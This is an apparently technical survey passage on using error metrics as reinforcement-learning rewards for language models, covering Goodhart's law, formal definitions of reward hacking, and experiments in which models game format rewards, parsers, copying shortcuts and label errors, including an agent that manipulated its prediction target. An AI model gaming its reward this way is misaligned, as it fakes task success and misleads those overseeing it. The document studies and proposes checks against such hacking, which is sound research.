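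They switched to a logarithmic reward, which converts a rating $v$ into a probability of $0.1 + 0.08v$ and takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The conversion keeps the reward finite but changes the best rating, so a solution with a 70 per cent chance of being correct should get 7.5, and one with a chance of 90 per cent or more should get 10. A user who reads a 10 as certainty would therefore be overconfident. The new reward doesn't remove the effect of GRPO's division either. If a group contains only two different ratings of a solution, the logarithmic and squared-error rewards give the same advantages.

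Before training, the verifier gave almost every solution a 10, and about half the solutions were correct regardless of rating. After training, it used more of the scale, and solutions with higher ratings were more often correct. When Garg and colleagues added programming problems, the ratings began to cluster around 5. They took this as a sign that the problems were too hard for the permitted response length, so they allowed longer responses and removed the hardest problems. A rating of 5 has the highest expected reward when the verifier's estimated chance of success is 50%. Under absolute error, every rating would have the same expected reward in that case.

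### Sampling from a stated distribution

A model can state the right probabilities and still fail to follow them when it generates answers. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent. Yet for five of six common families of distributions, it correctly identified the type and parameters of at least 90 per cent of the targets.

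No fixed reward for heads and tails can correct this, because training would favour whichever side had the higher reward. Scoring the whole group by how well it matches the target doesn't work in GRPO either. Every rollout gets the same score, so every advantage is zero. Arabi and colleagues instead reward each rollout for an outcome that the rest of the group has produced too rarely:

$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

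Here $x_i$ is the outcome that rollout $i$ produced, $q(x_i)$ is how often it should occur, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other rollouts. Suppose a coin should land heads 70 per cent of the time and a group of five rollouts contains four heads and one tail. For each head, three of the other four are heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.1. The tail's reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0) = 0.6.

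Arabi and colleagues subtract the group's average but don't divide by the standard deviation. With only two outcomes, the division would discard the size of the mismatch. They prove that the expected update reduces the squared distance from the target, apart from a small bias towards fewer outcomes, and this bias shrinks as the group grows.

Training brought the probability of heads for the coin with a 0.5 per cent target much closer to that target, but at 4.1 per cent it was still about eight times too high. The table shows results on five families of distributions that the model had not seen in training. Sampling error measures how much further the model's samples are from the target than a perfect sampler's would be by chance. The other columns show scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following.

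| Method | Sampling error | Knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best adjustment of sampling randomness | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for underproduced outcomes | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The supervised model matched the training distributions more closely, but lost much of its general ability. The reward also worked on survey questions that stated how people in a country had answered, removing at least 80 per cent of the sampling error. Training on those questions and on simulated draws from an urn lowered the knowledge score by 2.1 points.

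These tasks differ from ordinary prediction because the prompt usually gives the full target distribution. When a model learns to predict a delay or a rating, each training case has only one outcome, so the model must infer the probabilities from many cases.

The size of the reward was essential for rare outcomes. Arabi and colleagues tested a version that kept only the reward's sign, which indicates whether an outcome is too rare or too frequent but not by how much. In a group of 64 rollouts, an outcome with a target probability of 0.1 per cent counts as too rare when no other rollout produces it, and as too frequent otherwise. Training therefore raises its probability to about 1.1 per cent. On distributions with many rare outcomes, the typical distance from the target was 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full reward.

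## Cases in which a metric failed as a reward

A model can raise its reward without getting better at its task. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in 1975, when he observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control (cited in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

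How badly a metric fails as a reward depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a metric as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the metric is, on average, only 1 point above average on the goal. Choosing by the metric still helps, but half as much as it seems to. If the discrepancy has a heavy enough tail, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring answers.

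Reward hacking is the form this problem takes in reinforcement learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_{\text{reward}}$ and $J_{\text{true}}$ for a policy's average score on the training reward and on the true objective. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) < J_{\text{reward}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

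Range normalisation ranks all policies exactly as MAE does, so if the true objective is a low MAE, it can't give a worse policy a higher reward. Per-item normalisation can do so, as in the earlier example where the true value was 0 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. Always answering 5 had the higher per-item reward, although always answering 0 had the lower MAE.

This definition is so strict that almost any two different rewards are hackable once policies can choose actions at random, as Skalse and colleagues prove. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability alone doesn't show whether the trained policy will perform well or badly.

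*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by its outcome instead. It occurs when a reward correlates with the true objective on a base policy's answers, but the policy that maximises the reward does worse on the true objective than the base policy. Suppose the base policy in the 0-or-5 example gives each answer half the time. Its range-normalised score averages 0.75, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.90 across individual scored answers. The policy with the highest per-item reward always answers 5, and its range-normalised score averages only 0.70, which is worse than the base policy despite the high correlation.

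A reward built from an error metric can fail in three ways. The model can exploit the scoring program, for example by writing text that the program parses incorrectly. It can improve the metric while some unmeasured quality gets worse. It can also learn to reproduce mistakes in the recorded labels. Individual cases can't show how common these failures are. Skalse and colleagues mention a study by Pan and colleagues that found reward hacking in five of nine settings, but Pan's group had built those rewards to look for it.

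### Rewards for format and for readable answers

A small open experiment from 2026 trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 100 school mathematics problems, using GRPO. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer between tags. One run rewarded the tags alone, another rewarded any response that contained the right number anywhere, and a third combined the two with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. In the accuracy column, the last number in the response counts as the answer.

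| Reward | Responses with tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the tags-only reward, most of the decline in accuracy happened in the first 20 steps, by the end of which accuracy was 0.060. By then nearly every response had tags, so the responses within most groups received equal rewards, and nothing in the reward could bring accuracy back up.

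That result came from one run of a very small model, and the same kind of reward did no such harm to a larger one. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only for putting its answer in a box. This model did at least as well as one trained on wrong answers, which beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem.

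The small experiment also compared three rules for extracting the answer. It used a language model to identify the answer actually given in each of 500 responses, then computed an F1 score for each rule from these answers. F1 is high only if a rule accepts few wrong answers and rejects few right ones. Three further runs then used the rules as rewards. The table shows accuracy on 50 problems when the trained model always picks its most likely next word, as judged by the language model. It also shows accuracy on sampled responses, as judged by the last number in each response.

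| Rule used as reward | F1 as a measure | Accuracy, likeliest words | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.813 | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.938 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Number between tags | 0.473 | 0.480 | 0.282 |

The rule that worked best as a metric seems to have worked worst as a reward, scoring 0.320 after training, compared with 0.460 and 0.480 for the other rules. This could well be chance, because the gap is seven or eight answers out of 50, each rule had only one training run, and the rules rank differently when responses are sampled. A reading of the failed answers found ordinary arithmetic mistakes and no attempts to exploit the reward.

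In the run that rewarded numbers between tags, the model mostly learned to write answers that the program could read. The run's own score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, and the share of responses with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, but accuracy measured by the last number in each response rose only from 0.265 to 0.282. Multiplying the share with tags by this accuracy gives 0.11 before training and 0.25 after, close to the recorded scores.

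F1 can't predict this, because it describes the untrained model's responses and training changes them. It also treats wrong rejections and wrong acceptances alike. A rule that rejects right answers without tags teaches the model to use tags, which is often harmless. But a rule that accepts the right number anywhere in a response could teach the model to mention every rating on a scale from 1 to 5, since such a response would always be marked correct. The earlier loophole, in which an unreadable answer scores better than an honest guess, also hardly matters in an evaluation but can matter a great deal in training. Before reusing an evaluation's scoring program as a reward, a developer should therefore ask which of its mistakes the model could learn to cause more often.

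### Qualities that the metric leaves out

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a summarisation model with ROUGE as a reward. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. On news articles, reinforcement learning raised the single-word version, ROUGE-1, from 38.30 to 41.16, but human raters found the resulting summaries the least readable of those they compared.

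Paulus and colleagues then combined the reward with ordinary training on the reference summaries:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{supervised}}$$

ROUGE-1 fell to 39.87, but *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that five raters gave the result the highest average scores for both readability (7.04 out of 10) and relevance (7.45). The supervised part of the training objective acts partly like a KL penalty, since it keeps the model close to normal prose.

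Text-overlap metrics are still used as rewards. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about recorded speech. They used one overlap metric at a time as the reward and also reported the others. Metrics such as BLEU and METEOR compare the answer with a reference in somewhat different ways.

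| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.74 | 56.66 | 53.01 |
| Supervised | 40.88 | 65.13 | 64.64 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 68.56 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-1 reward | 38.81 | 68.87 | 60.65 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 66.99 | 70.25 |

Each reward gave the best result on its own metric. The model trained on ROUGE-1 scored 0.3 points higher on ROUGE-1 than the model trained on BLEU, but 6 points lower on BLEU and 8 points lower on METEOR. Every trained model still beat the untrained one on all three metrics. However, supervised training beat the ROUGE-1 reward on BLEU and METEOR, and readers would not have known this if the paper had trained on ROUGE-1 and reported only that metric.

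Elmakies and colleagues chose BLEU because it gave the highest average over six metrics, three of which are versions of ROUGE. All six compare an answer with a reference that a language model wrote. An answer that matches the reference except for one wrong name could score well on all six, so reporting more metrics of the same kind gives only limited protection against missing such errors.

The reward in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a rescaled error. A user asks a model to rewrite a text, for instance to make it harder to read without changing how formal it is. A program measures reading difficulty and formality, rescales each to between 0 and 1, and computes the distance between the rewritten text and the request. The reward increases as this distance shrinks.

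Chang and colleagues split this distance into two parts. Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction, relative to the size of the requested change. Side effects are the share of the actual change that was in another direction. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each part alone and on the full distance. Lower values are better in every column.

| Reward based on | Distance | Miscalibration | Side effects |
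|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Full distance | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on only one part of the distance made the other part worse. A model can avoid side effects completely by copying the text, and before training the model did this for 13 per cent of requests. Copying gives a miscalibration of 1. The model trained only to avoid side effects had a miscalibration of 1.463, so it missed the request by more than if it had changed nothing. Training on the full distance worked much better and eliminated the copying, but side effects still rose slightly, which a single average distance would not have shown.

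The reward also does not measure meaning, so an unrelated text with the right difficulty and formality would have a distance of 0. To keep such texts out of the results, Chang and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious rewrites and then checked the flagged ones by hand. They rejected at most six responses in any test set used for their main results, so this exploit was rare.

### Learning the mistakes in the labels

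Even a scoring program that works perfectly will reward a wrong answer if the recorded label is wrong. Zhu and Kang trained their mathematics model on 12,769 problems, each labelled with a wrong answer the model itself had given. Its accuracy on a standard test was 9 per cent lower than after training on correct labels, but its average training reward was 149 per cent higher. The model was already inclined to give those wrong answers, so it matched them easily.

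Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong labels in a version of this dataset were right. Earlier work had used that version to conclude that wrong labels do little harm. Zhu and Kang also corrected ordinary human mistakes in 62 per cent of the labels in a sample of 600 database-query problems. Models trained on the original labels were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

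These experiments used exact-match rewards. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that a model's rollouts can produce from those they can't. Under exact match, a wrong label that no rollout produces gives the whole group a reward of 0, so it has no effect on training. An error-based reward can still train the model toward such a label, because one rollout is usually closer to it than another. If a true rating of 5 appears in the data as 1, an answer of 4 gets a higher reward than an answer of 5.

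A few scattered mistakes of this sort barely change the median, but the model learns to repeat a consistent one. If the raters always scored one point too low, copying that error would also improve the model's MAE on their new ratings, so only labels from an independent source would reveal the problem.

### When partial credit gets in the way

Credit for near misses is the main advantage of an error-based reward, but it can also give a model a reason to stop short. A student project trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Early versions of its reward gave credit for coming close and ran into farming, where a model collects this credit with short, wrong equations instead of solving the problem. The final version gave 1 for an exact solution and, for a valid equation that missed by $d$,

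$$r = 0.1 + \frac{0.08}{1 + d}$$

An equation that misses the target by 1 earns a reward of 0.14. With this reward, the model solved 50.4 per cent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 41.2 per cent without credit for closeness. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved slightly fewer than the model without that credit (62.0 per cent compared with 63.6 per cent), because its attempts had become nearly identical.

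The project's explanation, that a wrong equation can never earn as much as a right one, isn't sufficient, because a near miss can still earn more on average than a serious attempt. Suppose the model can always produce a near miss, while a serious attempt either succeeds and earns 1 or ends far from the target and earns about 0.1. With the formula above, the near miss earns more on average only if the attempt has less than about a 4 per cent chance of success. If the 0.08 in the formula were 0.8, a near miss would earn 0.5, which is more than the average reward for any attempt with less than a 44 per cent chance.

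Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that partial credit can slow a model down even when the exact answer clearly pays best. In their simplest setting, the model has a score for each answer, from which it computes the answer's probability. Each score grows at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times its advantage. Suppose the true rating is 5 and the model answers 5 in 2 per cent of cases, 4 in 50 per cent and 1 in 48 per cent. With rescaled rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0, the average reward is 0.395. The growth rates are

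$$0.02 \times 0.605 = 0.012 \quad\text{for 5}, \qquad 0.50 \times 0.355 = 0.178 \quad\text{for 4}$$

The score for 4 grows about 15 times as fast as the score for 5. Shang and colleagues prove that such a model can stay near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough. An exact-match reward would raise the score for 5 and lower the score for 4 from the start. Giving 4 no reward is wrong under the true objective, but here it helps the model learn the best answer.

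They also find that a wrong reward matters little if the model hardly ever gives that answer, or if the reward is below the model's initial average reward. Whether a wildly wrong delay forecast earns 0 or −20 should then make almost no difference. But it can under GRPO, because one extreme reward changes the standard deviation used to scale all the others in its group.

Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two writing rules at once. They compared a reward that gave half credit for each rule with one that gave credit only when the model followed both. When one rule was much easier than the other, the half-credit reward could lead the model to learn only the easy rule, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the rules were about equally hard, either reward tended to work. For some pairs of rules, the model learned both with the half-credit reward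 but failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

This is probably less of a problem for ratings and delays. If the true value is 5, a model that moves from predicting 1 to predicting 4 improves its MAE, because its error on that example falls from 4 to 1. The theory also predicts a smaller obstacle when the mediocre and the best answer have similar internal representations, as neighbouring numbers may have.

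### Labels compared with learned judges

One argument for error metrics is that they are harder to game than a neural network that judges quality. Wording cannot change the difference between a prediction and a label, whereas a learned judge can pick up false signs of quality. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers also tend to be long, so a judge may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Laidlaw and colleagues note that training too hard on a learned reward eventually produces nonsense. Rules can also be inspected, which is one reason Chang and colleagues chose them.

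I think the defence shows only that the subtraction is safe. The model can still exploit the parser, the labels and anything the metric ignores. The defence also assumes that the model can't influence the value it has to predict. The agent in Wang's text game could, and it ended up making perfect predictions without completing any tasks.

### Checks during and after training

The simplest check is to report the raw MAE on held-out items next to the reward, because the reward can improve while the MAE gets worse. Suppose a model's errors in predicting two delays are 25 and 40 minutes, and after more training they are 5 and 200. With a tolerance of 30 minutes and $\alpha = 1$, the average reward rises from 0.08 to 0.42, while the MAE rises from 32.5 to 102.5 minutes.

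The score of the best constant answer and separate errors for rare and common values belong in the same table, because they help show whether the predictions have merely clustered near the common values.

At least one other measure should have different weaknesses from the reward. For a reward based on ROUGE, human ratings are more useful than BLEU. For a numeric prediction, the measure could be performance on a small set of independently checked labels, or a rating of the explanation given with the number. The share of readable answers should also be reported separately, since the Qwen experiment shows how easily an increase in it can be mistaken for an increase in accuracy.

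Someone should also read the rollouts with the highest rewards. If a reward equals the true quality plus some error, these rollouts are the most likely to have large positive errors. Estimating how common a problem is also requires a random sample. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in a final sample of 100 decisions by their automatic label checker, and calculated that the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

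These checks need enough test items. Verma describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also describes a ranking based on 36 test items that changed when the test was expanded to 500. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error of its accuracy is about 8 percentage points with 36 items and about 2 with 500.
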